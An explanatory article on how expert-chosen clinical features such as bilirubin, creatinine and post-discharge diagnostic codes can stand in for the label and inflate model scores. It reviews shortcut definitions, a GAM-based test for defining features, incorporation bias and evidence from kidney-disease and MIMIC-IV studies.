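# Shortcut learning from expert-chosen features that stand in for the label

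## What a shortcut is, and how an expert-chosen feature can become one

Shortcut learning happens when a predictive model gets correct answers by relying on a pattern that does not hold outside its training data. The best-known cases involve images. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks that recognise cows well only when the cows are on grass. It also describes a pneumonia detector that had learned to tell hospitals apart, partly from a metal token on the X-ray. The detector could score reasonably well by using each hospital's pneumonia rate, without learning much about pneumonia.

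Nobody chose grass or metal tokens as inputs; they were part of the images. Curated features are input variables with a human meaning that an expert chose, defined or scored, such as a creatinine level, a drug or a questionnaire response. Giving a model only curated features keeps out the metal token, but it does not guarantee that the model learns anything about the disease, because a sensible clinical variable can also predict the recorded answer for the wrong reason.

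### Features, labels and scores

In supervised prediction, a model learns from past cases. In a hospital dataset, each case is a patient with a set of features (age, heart rate, blood values) and a label, the recorded answer that the model must learn to predict, such as "sepsis" or "died in hospital". A training algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels in the training data. A flexible model could do this by memorising the patients, so developers set some patients aside at random as a held-out test set and score the finished model on them. Because the split is random, the test patients come from the same hospitals and years as the training patients, and the same procedure produced their labels.

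A common score is the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the label above a randomly chosen patient who does not. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC of 0.95 means that the model's ranking agrees closely with the label, which a person or a formula recorded and which may not accurately reflect who was ill.

### Where medical labels and curated features come from

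Sepsis, a dangerous organ failure in response to infection, is a useful example because researchers have labelled it in several ways. One way, which is slow and expensive, is to ask specialists. *Sepsis in silico*, a review of how to define the condition in electronic records, describes a project in which an 18-member committee labelled 375 emergency visits. Two experts assessed each case, and another stepped in if they disagreed.

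Billing codes are much easier to obtain. Clinicians, or trained coders who read the clinicians' notes, assign each admission codes from the International Classification of Diseases. *Machine-Learned Codes from EHR Data Predict Hard Outcomes* calls this process laborious and prone to error. According to *Sepsis in silico*, sepsis labels from these codes have high specificity and low sensitivity. They seldom mark a patient who lacks the condition, but they miss many who have it.

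A third method is to compute a rule-derived label. Under the Sepsis-3 consensus definition, a patient has sepsis if they have a suspected or verified infection and an organ dysfunction score of at least 2. The score is based on thresholds for measurements such as creatinine and blood pressure. Researchers write similar rules for many other conditions, combining diagnosis codes, prescriptions and information from notes, and then check them against a gold standard, as *When algorithms infer gender* explains. The choice of rule matters. *Healthsheet* (2022), a questionnaire for documenting health datasets, asks dataset builders which definition they used and which features went into it, and gives acute kidney injury as an example of a condition with several definitions.

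These methods mix in practice. The sepsis committee had access to the full electronic record and followed the Sepsis-3 guidelines, so its verdicts were expert judgements but also drew on much of what a model would receive as input. A label is independent only if it is produced without the model's input features, such as a diagnosis by a specialist who has not seen them.

Experts choose features using much the same knowledge that was used to define the label. A clinician asked what might predict kidney disease will name the renal blood tests, which are also part of the disease's definition. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a 2026 systematic review, found that many studies classifying current disease used laboratory values that contribute to its definition or staging. Choosing features for their clinical relevance is therefore a poor way to exclude those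 that stand in for the label, and may even favor them.

### Conserved paths

*A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* (Bellamy, Hernán and Beam, 2022) offers a way to sort features by their causal connection to the target, using causal diagrams. In these diagrams, each variable is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B or its probability. A path is any chain of arrows that joins two variables, whichever way the arrows point. An open path carries a statistical association. A common cause opens a path between its two effects, and an analyst can close that path by comparing only cases in which the common cause has the same value. But if two arrows on a path point into the same variable, the path is closed until the analyst holds that variable or one of its effects fixed.

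Their example is a model that detects COVID-19 from chest X-rays, trained at four hospitals and intended for others as well. Bellamy and colleagues distinguish three types of feature:

- Non-shortcut features connect to the target only through open paths that are conserved between training and use. Infection clouds the lungs at any hospital, so lung opacity belongs here.
- Shortcut features have at least one open path that is not conserved. Some of the four hospitals treat more COVID-19 patients, and each stamps its own watermark on its X-rays, so the watermark predicts infection there and is of little use at a fifth hospital with a different stamp or none.
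- Irrelevant features, such as the number of ribs, have no open path to the target in the training data.

Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on whether its path to the target is conserved, not on whether the link is causal. In their diagram, infection causes the watermark by way of the admitting hospital, yet the watermark is still a shortcut. In other diagrams, the shortcut shares a common cause with the target, or itself affects the target, but only in the training setting. Conversely, a link can be dependable even when neither variable causes the other. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which can each predict the other because both follow the phase of the moon.

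Whether the watermark counts as a shortcut also depends on where the model will be used. If only the four hospitals ever use it, and they keep their stamps and their mix of patients, the link between the watermark and the label holds and the watermark is no longer a shortcut, even though the pixels are the same.

Bellamy and colleagues hold that data alone cannot separate shortcuts from non-shortcuts. With enough training data, a model will discard the number of ribs, but it will keep both lung opacity and the watermark, because both have open paths to the target and improve its predictions. Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example in which stars always appear in the top right or bottom left of a picture and moons in the other two corners. A simple network learns the corners, since nothing in the training pictures shows that shape was the intended rule. Bellamy and colleagues propose that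 people list the settings where the model will run, work out which features will lose their link to the target there, and remove those features before training, for example by cropping out the watermarks. They concede that some shortcuts are hard for experts to spot, such as the faint signature that different makes of scanner leave in an image. They also concede that their scheme is "qualitative", with no measure of how well a path must hold up to count as conserved.

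The claim is strongest when all the data come from a single setting. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) proposes a test that compares several environments, such as hospitals or recording devices. Causal and spurious features may look equally important within one environment, but a model's reliance on the spurious ones becomes unstable across environments. Somebody still has to know which environments to compare, and the method assumes that the underlying causal mechanism is the same in all of them.

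### A feature that never breaks

The conserved-path criterion works less well for curated features than for watermarks. The liver part of the organ-dysfunction score depends on a single blood value, bilirubin. Bilirubin is therefore a defining feature, meaning an input to the rule that produced the label. Because its link to the label holds at every hospital that applies the rule, the scheme of Bellamy and colleagues classes it as a non-shortcut feature, like lung opacity. Yet a model that predicts the liver score from bilirubin has only relearned a table of thresholds that doctors already had, without learning anything about the disease.

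Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, treat defining features, which are part of the label's definition, as a separate problem from both shortcuts and label leakage. Label leakage means that the features contain information about the label that the model would not legitimately have in use. They argue that a doctor may properly look at bilirubin, and that the problem is using it twice, as an input and in the definition of the label. Others define leakage more broadly and would include this case. The term "label proxy" covers all of these, and means a feature that predicts the label because of how the label or the data were produced, not because of the condition itself.

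Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) say in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that the field still lacks a unified formal definition of a shortcut. They count three existing approaches, based on failure when the data change, causal structure, and brittleness under small adversarial changes to the input. They then add a definition that compares two features, A and B. For pairs of cases that differ in A but share B, they measure how much more often the model separates the two cases than the labels do. They then repeat the measurement with A and B exchanged. If the excess is greater for A, then A is a shortcut relative to B.

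*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) defines a shortcut using conditional independence. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. Given the core part, the spurious part carries further information about the target during training but not in deployment.

Neither definition counts bilirubin as a shortcut. Bilirubin is as informative about the label in deployment as it was in training, so under Tanaka and colleagues' definition it cannot be spurious. Li and colleagues call a feature "core" if two cases share its value exactly when they share a label, and they prove that a core feature can never be a shortcut relative to anything else. Whether bilirubin is above or below a cut-off meets this condition when the label is computed from that same cut-off. Both definitions assume that the label is true, which is the assumption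 that needs questioning here.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) comes closer by calling a correlation spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way, even if the correlation is perfect. But someone must then decide what is relevant, and bilirubin is plainly relevant to the liver. Bell and Wang reviewed 65 machine-learning papers and found that researchers mostly judge case by case, calling a correlation spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, fails on new data, is not what a human would use, or does harm. Very few papers relied on a formal causal definition.

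The problem also occurs outside medicine. *MINAR* (2026) examined a neural network trained to compute both the shortest distances in a graph and which points can be reached from a starting point. The network predicted reachability entirely from its own distance estimates, a shortcut that the paper describes as invisible "even to a large out-of-distribution test set". Changing the data exposes a shortcut only if the change breaks the link between the shortcut feature and the label.

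### Two kinds of overfitting

A held-out test set can catch ordinary overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of the patients it trained on and so does worse on new ones. *Foundations of Machine Learning-Based Clinical Prediction Modeling* defines overfitting by this difference between training and testing performance. A slightly lower test score is normal, but a far lower one suggests overfitting. Geirhos and colleagues, by contrast, describe shortcuts as features that work on a random held-out test set and fail only on data that differ systematically from the training set.

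Label-dependent overfitting means fitting the way one dataset's labels were produced. Held-out data labelled in the same way cannot reveal it, because those labels come from the same procedure that the model has learned. Hagmann and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the liver score from 43 clinical measurements, including bilirubin, in data from 620 intensive-care patients in Mannheim. Its accuracy was 99.7% on the training data and 97% on the test data. They thought this gap was so small that it called for an investigation, although the model was performing very well by the usual standard.

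The test set measures how often the model's answer matches the label that the rule computes from a patient's measurements. A clinician wants to know how often the answer matches the patient's true condition. As the model comes to reproduce the rule, its test accuracy approaches 100%, while its accuracy about the disease approaches that of the rule. If the rule diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly, a model with a perfect test score does too, and adding more patients labelled by the same rule will not change that. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) says that good performance on such labels is "only as good as the underlying criteria".

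External validation, which means testing a finished model on patients from a site or population that supplied no training data, has the same limit. It detects a shortcut such as a watermark much better than a random split does. But if the new hospital assigns labels by the same rule, the defining feature will predict them just as well there. More labels from that rule can't show the difference between r(x) and d, so the test needs an independent label.

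### What a feature's name leaves open

An advantage of curated features is that a person can read the list, but the reader learns only what was measured from a feature's name, not why the measurement predicts the label. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a study that predicted hypertension using features that included the use of anti-hypertensive drugs. Any clinician would recognise that variable as related to blood pressure. The problem is whether it is available at the prediction time, the moment when the model must give its answer using only information stored by then. A new patient has no prescription yet, so the feature is missing when it is needed. If there is a prescription, a doctor has already made the diagnosis and the prediction is trivial. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that judging whether a feature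 is legitimate takes domain knowledge and depends on the problem, and they decline to divide such cases into subtypes.

Tanaka and colleagues measured the damage in a case from outside medicine. Researchers in numerical optimisation have designed features that summarise the shape of a problem, so that a model can predict which search algorithm will do best on it. Some algorithms use only the order of the values they find. Tanaka and colleagues stretched the values of the test problems in ways that preserved their order. The two algorithms they studied behaved exactly as before, so the right predictions did not change. But the features did change, and the model's R² (the share of variation it explains) fell from 0.85 to 0.23. A model restricted to features that the stretching did not affect scored 0.45 before and after. All the features had a definition and a purpose, but reading the definitions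 would not have shown how much of the 0.85 depended on information that the algorithms do not use.

An expert-chosen feature can become a proxy for the label in several ways. It can be part of how the label is defined. *Label leakage unmasked* identifies this problem in public autism-screening datasets, where the questionnaire items are inputs to the rule that assigns the diagnosis. A feature can also enter the record after the outcome, as diagnostic codes do when hospitals finalise them only after discharge, according to *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*. It can record what a clinician already suspected or did, in which case the model may only be confirming the doctor's first hypothesis. It can be an expert's rating, or a named concept, that someone scored already knowing the diagnosis. Finally, it can be a sound clinical marker whose link to the label changes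 between populations, as might happen where medical centres differ in how they prescribe statins, an example from *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*.

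## Features that are ingredients of the label

When a fixed rule produces the label, anyone who knows the rule can work out what a model will learn before training starts. Let x stand for all the features of one patient, and x_R for the few that the rule uses. The label is then

y = g(x_R)

where g is the rule. In the liver part of SOFA, the organ-dysfunction score behind the Sepsis-3 definition, x_R is a single number, the patient's bilirubin, and g is a table of cut-offs.

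### Why the rule beats every other predictor

Suppose training minimizes the average squared error. The best prediction for a patient is then E[y | x], the average label of all patients with the same features. These patients also share x_R, so the rule gives them all the same label, g(x_R), and predicting that label gives zero error. The same prediction is best under any other error measure that is lowest when the prediction equals the label. A flexible model with enough data will therefore approach g, regardless of how well g captures the disease.

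Every other feature becomes redundant. Information theory has a compact way to write this, in which H(y | x) is the uncertainty about y that remains once x is known. If x_O stands for the features that the rule ignores, the information they add for someone who already knows x_R is

I(y; x_O | x_R) = H(y | x_R) − H(y | x_R, x_O) = 0 − 0 = 0

Both terms are zero because x_R settles the label by itself.

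Using the other features can even lower the model's accuracy on the labels. For example, two patients may both have a normal bilirubin of 1.0 mg/dl, though one has a failing liver that so far shows only in other blood tests. The rule scores both patients 0. A model that used the other tests to tell them apart would correctly identify the failing liver but get one of the labels wrong, so training would push it away from the better answer.

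The result is exact only if the features include all of the rule's inputs, with the same values the rule used. If the rule takes the worst value in 24 hours and the model has only the latest one, other features become useful again because they help estimate the worst one. The model is still reconstructing the rule, but less directly.

### Three rules from one intensive-care unit

Hagmann and colleagues examined three such rules in their Mannheim data, which came from a surgical intensive-care unit. They had 323,404 measurement points for training and 80,671 for testing. Since they computed the labels themselves, they knew which features went into them and could check whether a statistical test would identify those features from the data alone.

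The kidney score has two ingredients, unlike the liver score. It gives points for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, and separate points for the day's urine output. The score is the higher of the two point values.

| Points | Bilirubin (mg/dl) | Creatinine (mg/dl) | Urine (ml/day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to 1.2 | up to 1.2 | above 500 |
| 1 | 1.2 to 1.9 | 1.2 to 1.9 | |
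| 2 | 1.9 to 5.9 | 1.9 to 3.4 | |
| 3 | 5.9 to 11.9 | 3.4 to 4.9 | 200 to 500 |
| 4 | above 11.9 | above 4.9 | below 200 |

The third label, Sepsis-3, requires both infection and a SOFA score of at least 2. Hagmann and colleagues used the highest SOFA total from the past 24 hours. If each condition is coded as 0 or 1, the label is the product of the two.

### How the two-step test works

The test relies on generalized additive models, or GAMs, which predict by adding up one curve per feature:

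prediction = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

Here b is a constant, and the fitting procedure learns the shape of each curve from the data. A curve can take almost any shape, but the contribution of bilirubin depends only on bilirubin. This restriction makes the model easy to read, because an analyst can plot each feature's curve. A feature whose curve is flat at zero contributes nothing.

Hagmann and colleagues measure how well a GAM fits by its explained deviance, D². For a numerical label with normally distributed errors, this is the same as R², the share of variation that the model explains:

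D² = 1 − Σ(yₙ − μₙ)² / Σ(yₙ − ȳ)²

where yₙ is the label of case n, μₙ is the model's prediction for it and ȳ is the average label. A model that gives everyone the average scores 0%, and one that reproduces every label scores 100%. (The general definition uses differences in log-likelihood instead of squared errors.) They also measure complexity by the effective degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of independent parameters that the curves use up.

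The analyst begins with a handful of candidates, for example the features that correlate most strongly with the label, and then takes two steps:

1. Fit a GAM to every combination of candidates and look for a D² close to 100%. If several combinations tie, choose the least complex.
2. Add the remaining candidates to the chosen model. If their curves all go flat, which Hagmann and colleagues call nullification, the chosen features are defining features.

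The second step separates a feature that defines the label from one that only predicts it strongly. Two strong predictors normally both contribute to the prediction, but when one feature determines the label, the others add nothing.

| Label | Defining features found | D² with them | D² without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver score | Bilirubin | 100% | 26% |
| Kidney score | Creatinine, 24-hour urine | 95% | 25% |
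| Sepsis-3 | Suspected infection | 98% | 6% |

For the liver score, every model that included bilirubin reached 100%, and the simplest of these used bilirubin alone. The other candidate features were two liver enzymes, a clotting measure and the platelet count. Without bilirubin, the GAM's curves for all four rose or fell. With bilirubin included, those four curves were flat and the bilirubin curve rose in steps at the cut-offs in the table, which shows that the GAM had learned the scoring rule from the data.

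The kidney score is a harder case, because a sum of curves cannot represent a maximum. If the worst creatinine and the worst urine output each add 4 points, a patient with both gets 8 from the sum, but the true score is the larger of the two, which is 4. This is presumably why D² stopped at 95%. The curves for creatinine and urine output still resembled the rule. The curves for the other four candidates were flat, including the one for blood urea nitrogen, which doctors routinely use to assess the kidneys.

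In the sepsis data, suspected infection reached 98% by itself. The remaining candidates were the 24-hour SOFA score, white blood cells, cardiac output, sodium and C-reactive protein (CRP, a marker of inflammation), and together they reached only 6%. The effect of the SOFA score also became flat when suspected infection was added to the model, although the score is half of the definition of sepsis.

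### A neural network that learned the thresholds

The same test works on a finished model whose training data and internal weights are secret. The analyst runs the model on some test patients and fits the GAMs to its predictions instead of to the labels. Hagmann and colleagues did this with their liver-score neural network that took all 43 measurements as input and was 97% accurate on test data. A GAM with bilirubin reproduced the network's predictions with a D² of 99%, and its curve closely followed the official cut-offs. Without bilirubin, D² was 40%.

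They then tested the trained network with every patient's bilirubin set to the average value. The network output 0 in 99.7% of cases, and its accuracy fell to 76.3%, about what it would have scored by always outputting 0. The experiment also shows that the network made little use of the other 42 measurements. With bilirubin fixed, only these could change the output, and they did so for at most a few patients in a thousand.

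A network trained without bilirubin from the start reached 76% accuracy, no better than always predicting 0. Its predictions still varied with the other measurements, and a GAM fitted to those predictions had a D² of 39% with bilirubin among its features and 34% without, so there was no sign of a single dominant ingredient.

Hagmann and colleagues conclude that a model trained on defining features fails when those features are missing because it has not learned any alternative patterns. The test-time result supports this well. The retrained network is weaker evidence that there were useful alternatives to learn. The other measurements may contain little information about the bilirubin score, or a network trained on data that are three-quarters zeros may do well enough by predicting 0 most of the time. An AUROC for scores above zero would help distinguish these explanations, but accuracy can't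 because the zeros dominate it.

### What the test can miss

The SOFA score went flat because almost all infected patients in the unit already met the SOFA condition. Of 28,122 observations with an infection, only 522 had a 24-hour SOFA score below 2. A patient in this unit with a suspected infection therefore had a 98.1% chance of a positive sepsis label, and the SOFA condition almost never changed the result. The test recovered the rule as it operated in Mannheim, which was effectively "suspected infection", instead of the rule as written. On an ordinary ward, where more infected patients have healthy organs, the SOFA condition would matter, and a model that had learned only the infection condition would raise many false alarms. The test missed SOFA even though it is part of the written Sepsis-3 definition, so the test can't replace the documentation.

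Hagmann and colleagues sketch a proof that nullification works if a GAM can approximate the rule. As the data grow, the rule's inputs keep non-zero curves and all other curves shrink to zero. The kidney score shows that the method can tolerate some violation of this assumption, but some rules violate it completely. Suppose that a rule flags patients who have exactly one of two abnormal signs, and that each sign occurs independently in half of all patients. Neither sign alone helps predict the label, so the best additive model has a D² of zero, even though the two signs together determine the label. Choosing candidates by their correlation with the label would discard both signs before the test began. Hagmann and colleagues defend their choice of GAMs by pointing out that most of the consensus definitions they know combine measurements by sums, maxima or logical AND, and they tested an example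 of each.

It is also unclear how close to 100% is close enough. They accepted 95% for the kidney score, where they already knew the answer. An analyst who found 90% in an unfamiliar dataset would have to decide whether this was a distorted rule or an unusually good predictor.

The test finds features that are sufficient to reproduce the label, but even with more data it cannot show whether such a feature is an input to the labeling rule or a copy of its output. A column that copies the label, such as a diagnosis entered afterwards, would also reach 100% and flatten every other curve. Distinguishing the two requires finding out how the dataset was made.

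### Keeping labels and features apart

One of the two remedies that Hagmann and colleagues propose is to keep the labelling process separate from the input features. A developer might do this by deleting the rule's inputs from the feature list, which is easy but removes measurements that a doctor would use. It also leaves the label unchanged, so a model without bilirubin still learns to predict a bilirubin score from whatever features correlate with bilirubin. A more thorough way to separate the two is to obtain an independent label.

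Their other remedy keeps all the features but has the model forecast the measurements themselves, such as tomorrow's bilirubin and creatinine. The developer then applies the consensus definition to the forecasts. Today's values don't determine tomorrow's, so the model has to learn how a patient's physiology develops. The rule is a visible final step, and a hospital that prefers another definition can substitute it without retraining the model. Any mistakes in the rule remain, however, and the paper doesn't test the proposal.

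The Mannheim experiments all used features and labels from the same time, but Hagmann and colleagues expect the problem to persist when a model predicts a later label directly, because successive measurements of the same patient resemble each other. Many datasets fill in a missing measurement with the last recorded value, which makes the problem worse. If a laboratory measures bilirubin in the morning and not again that day, the morning value is also used as the evening value, and the "future" label is a function of a number already in the model's input.

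### An older name for the problem

Research on diagnostic tests has long had a name for a very similar problem, incorporation bias, although Hagmann and colleagues wrote that nobody had discussed their problem in the literature before. A study of a diagnostic test compares the test under evaluation, called the index test, with a reference or "gold" standard, which is used to determine who has the disease. Incorporation bias occurs when the index test is part of the reference standard.

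The underlying principle goes back at least to *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978). Ransohoff and Feinstein reviewed a series of investigations to find out why many medical tests had been introduced with optimism but later proved worthless. One of the two causes they identified was that researchers had not interpreted the test and established the true diagnosis independently of each other, which can make a test look better than it is.

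Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, explain that incorporation raises both sensitivity (the share of ill patients the test detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). For example, suppose a test is right about 80 of 100 ill people and 80 of 100 healthy people, so that its sensitivity and specificity are both 80% against an independent standard. Now suppose the doctors who set the reference diagnosis can read the test result, and they wrongly defer to it in half of the 40 cases where it is mistaken. Ten ill people the test missed now count as healthy, and ten healthy people it flagged now count as ill. Both figures rise to 90%, although the test is no better. If the doctors deferred every time, both figures would be 100%, as for a model that has all the inputs of a rule-derived label.

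Kohn and colleagues give the example of a study that reported how well troponin T, a protein released by damaged heart muscle, predicted major cardiac events. These events included heart attacks, which the study defined by a raised troponin T, though the study was mainly about a different marker. In another of their examples, two cardiologists decided from patients' charts who had acute heart failure. The cardiologists did not see the result of the blood test under evaluation, but they did see the chest X-rays, and an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. Kohn and colleagues take this to show only that heart size weighed heavily in the cardiologists' decisions.

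The cardiologists' case is looser than y = g(x_R) because it involves no fixed formula. Some methodologists distinguish the two situations. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* uses "diagnostic review bias" for a reader who knows the index result while judging the reference test, and "incorporation bias" for an index test that is part of the reference standard. Kohn and colleagues call both incorporation bias. According to the Catalog of Bias, an online reference work, incorporation is most frequent when the reference standard combines several tests, as most consensus definitions do. Its example is prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker that some studies evaluated against a cancer diagnosis based partly on the same marker.

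Incorporation can also distort a comparison between two tests. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* examined 18 studies of procalcitonin, a blood marker for infection in newborns. In 10 of them, researchers compared procalcitonin with an older test, such as CRP, that was also part of the reference standard. This would tend to favour the older test. The machine-learning equivalent would be to compare two models when only one has the inputs to the rule that defines the label.

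Prediction researchers had also made the principle a routine check before 2023. PROBAST, a tool for judging the risk of bias in studies of prediction models, dates from 2019 (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025, *PROBAST+AI*). One of its questions, listed in *Artificial intelligence in the diagnosis and prognosis of ocular trauma*, is "Were predictors excluded from the outcome definition?" The glossary of its successor, PROBAST+AI, limits "data leakage" to development data being used in the evaluation, so a feature that is part of the label's definition would not count as leakage there.

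The claim of novelty therefore doesn't hold for the problem itself. But Hagmann and colleagues show how completely a neural network can come to rely on the rule, and they add a way to look for the ingredients when an analyst has only a dataset or a model's predictions. Answering PROBAST's question, by contrast, requires knowing how the researchers defined the outcome.

### When reproducing a rule is the right task

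Applying a consensus definition is legitimate. Hospitals do it every day, and a program that marks every patient whose records meet the criteria for kidney disease can be useful for staging and triage. In this task, the user wants the label itself, so high agreement with it is a good result.

If all the inputs are available, a few lines of code will compute the rule exactly, while the Mannheim network got 3% of its test cases wrong. A learned version makes more sense when the rule takes a lot of computation or when some of its inputs will often be missing. In the second case, developers need to train and test the model with those inputs missing, because a score on complete data is weak evidence of how well the model will perform without them.

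Defining features are also legitimate when the outcome lies in the future. The Kidney Failure Risk Equation estimates the risk that people with chronic kidney disease will later develop kidney failure. It uses age, sex, the estimated filtration rate of the kidneys and the amount of albumin (a blood protein) in the urine. The last two are the main measurements for classifying a patient's current disease, but the equation uses them to predict a later outcome.

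Agreement with the rule becomes misleading when researchers present it as something else, such as early detection, a discovery about the disease, or evidence that the model doesn't need the tests that define the disease.

### How common the problem is

The most complete evidence comes from research on kidney disease. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* covers 169 machine-learning studies published between 2021 and 2026. Its reviewers counted a study as predicting the future only if it had an identifiable starting time, features available at or before that time, a later outcome and a definite period in between. Having "prediction" in the title or using a neural network designed for sequences was not enough.

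By this standard, 122 of the 169 studies (72%) classified disease that was already present. Only 46 (27%) predicted future outcomes. Of these, 17 predicted new cases of kidney disease, 24 predicted how existing disease would progress, and 5 combined current and future tasks. The reviewers could not classify the remaining study.

A model can easily reconstruct the definition of chronic kidney disease. Doctors diagnose the disease from abnormalities of kidney structure or function that last at least three months. In routine practice they rely mainly on the albumin measurement and the filtration rate, which they usually calculate from creatinine. A dataset that includes creatinine therefore contains a main ingredient of the label, even if it omits the filtration rate.

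The reviewers list four mechanisms of leakage. Features may encode the outcome directly or indirectly. A model meant to predict may use information from after the starting time. Researchers may process the data or select features before separating the training and test sets, or they may let the same patient appear in both. The reviewers do not say how many of the 122 current-disease studies used features that encode the outcome, and they stress that they are not accusing every such study of leakage.

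Their risk-of-bias ratings, made with PROBAST+AI, are the closest thing to a count. They rated the handling of the outcome as high-risk in 123 studies, low-risk in 39 and unclear in 7. They explain that the low-risk studies mostly predicted later kidney outcomes, while the high-risk ones mostly predicted outcomes that were measured at the same time as the features or encoded in them. They rated the handling of the features as unclear in 168 of the 169 studies, because the papers reported so little about when the measurements were made and whether they would be available when the model was used.

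Much of the apparent evidence also comes from the same few patients. Sixty studies used a public dataset of 400 cases from the UCI machine-learning repository or a direct copy of it. Another 10 used other public benchmarks, and all 70 classified current disease. Several studies reported accuracies at or near 100%, but results from the same 400 records are not independent confirmations. The reviewers decline to call the scores inflated without direct proof. An easy dataset, repeated tuning on a small sample, or inputs that help define the disease could each produce such scores, and readers cannot tell which did from the score alone.

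Feature rankings also can't show whether a model has learned more than the definition of the disease. Sixteen of the 169 studies used some method to explain their models, and among those that classified current disease, the explanations frequently put creatinine, measures of filtration and albumin among the important features. A kidney specialist would find this ranking sensible, but a model that had only relearned the definition would produce the same ranking.

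Rates are lower in other fields, though the comparisons are rough. *Prediction models for major adverse cardiovascular events after percutaneous coronary intervention*, a review of models for patients who have had a blocked heart artery opened, found overlap between features and outcome in 5 of 23 studies. For instance, some counted heart failure as an outcome, and their features included either the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat or a hormone fragment that rises when the heart is under strain. These features contribute to a diagnosis of heart failure without fully determining it, so the effect should be milder than with bilirubin.

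In cancer research, *Risk of bias of prognostic models developed using machine learning* applied the PROBAST question to 152 models. The researchers had kept the features out of the outcome definition for 117 models (77%) and clearly had not for 6 (4%). The other 29 received neither answer. One likely reason for the difference is that cancer prognosis often concerns survival, and death is recorded directly rather than computed from a patient's blood values.

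The kidney studies that did predict future outcomes reported lower scores, and more of them had external validation, a demanding test (16 of 46, compared with 5 of the other 123). One used chest X-rays to predict later loss of kidney function. Its C-index, a measure similar to the AUROC for outcomes that occur over time, was 0.903 on internal data and 0.851 on external data. In another study, which predicted disease progression, the AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.85.

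## Features recorded after the outcome

A hospital database contains everything staff recorded about a past admission, including entries made after the outcome. A researcher building a model has access to the whole record, but when the model runs on a ward, its input is limited to what the hospital has stored so far.

### One admission, three kinds of time

In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan and colleagues imagine a patient who arrives at hospital with unspecified abdominal pain. Doctors diagnose appendicitis, the patient goes into septic shock, and several days later the patient has a cardiac arrest and dies. The table adds invented times to this story. Suppose a model estimates the patient's risk of death at 08:00 on Tuesday.

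| Item | Happens | Someone documents it | Database stores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Monday 06:00 | Monday 09:00 | Monday 09:00 |
| Blood test | Tuesday 07:30 (sample) | Tuesday 09:00 (result) | Tuesday 09:10 |
| Appendicitis | Before arrival | Tuesday 11:00 | Tuesday 11:20 |
| Septic shock | Wednesday 02:00 | Wednesday 04:00 | Wednesday 04:00 |
| Cardiac arrest and death | Friday 14:00 | Friday 15:00 | Friday 15:00 |
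| Final diagnostic codes | | After the stay ends | Two weeks later |

At 08:00 on Tuesday, the patient's abdominal pain is the only information available to the model. The patient already has appendicitis, but nobody has diagnosed it, and the laboratory has a blood sample but no result yet.

Let t be the prediction time. For each entry in the record, let e be the time of the event and s the time at which the database stored the entry. The model may use the entry only if

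s ≤ t

A researcher who instead selects entries by e ≤ t also includes events that had happened by t but had not yet reached the database, which in the table are the blood result and the appendicitis. A researcher who doesn't filter by time includes the cardiac arrest as well. Filtering by storage time is not enough if staff later change an entry, as they may with diagnostic codes during a stay. The researcher then needs the version that existed at t, and many research databases keep only the final one.

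### Predicting death from diagnostic codes

To see how well a model could do with hindsight, Ramadan and colleagues trained models to predict death in hospital using only the diagnostic codes from the same admission, deliberately leaving out vital signs, laboratory values and drugs. Their data came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients treated in the emergency department or intensive-care unit of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2019. They used 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients, and 8,417 of the admissions (2.0%) ended in death.

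The researchers split the admissions by date into training (70%), tuning (10%) and test (20%) sets, and kept patients in the training set out of the other two. On the test set, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.976, and two methods that combine many decision trees, XGBoost and random forest, had 0.973 and 0.971. All three scored higher than published models trained on the same database with many more kinds of feature.

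The logistic regression shows where this performance came from. It gives each code an odds ratio, the factor by which the code multiplies the odds of death when the other codes stay the same. These were the five largest:

| Code | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Subdural haemorrhage with deep coma | 390 | 29 to 5,284 |
| Cardiac arrest | 220 | 160 to 302 |
| Brain death | 113 | 13 to 948 |
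| Encounter for palliative care | 98 | 83 to 116 |
| Transient visual loss | 96 | 46 to 203 |

If a patient's other codes imply a 2% risk of death, adding the palliative-care code raises the predicted risk to about 67%. Among the tree-based models, palliative care was the most important feature for the random forest, and a "do not resuscitate" code was the most important for XGBoost.

Hospitals finalise these codes after discharge, so nobody could have used them to treat the patient. Some of them also record the outcome or something very close to it. A model that predicts death from a code for brain death is using what amounts to the label itself, so it would be useless for early warning even if the code were recorded immediately.

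Some important codes work differently. Acute maxillary sinusitis, a sinus infection, had an odds ratio of 37. Ramadan and colleagues attribute such results to rare diagnoses that happened to be more common among the patients who died. XGBoost ranked a superficial corneal injury 17th. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians record minor problems like this when a patient is stable, so the code could signal a low risk of death, which is plausible but which they did not test.

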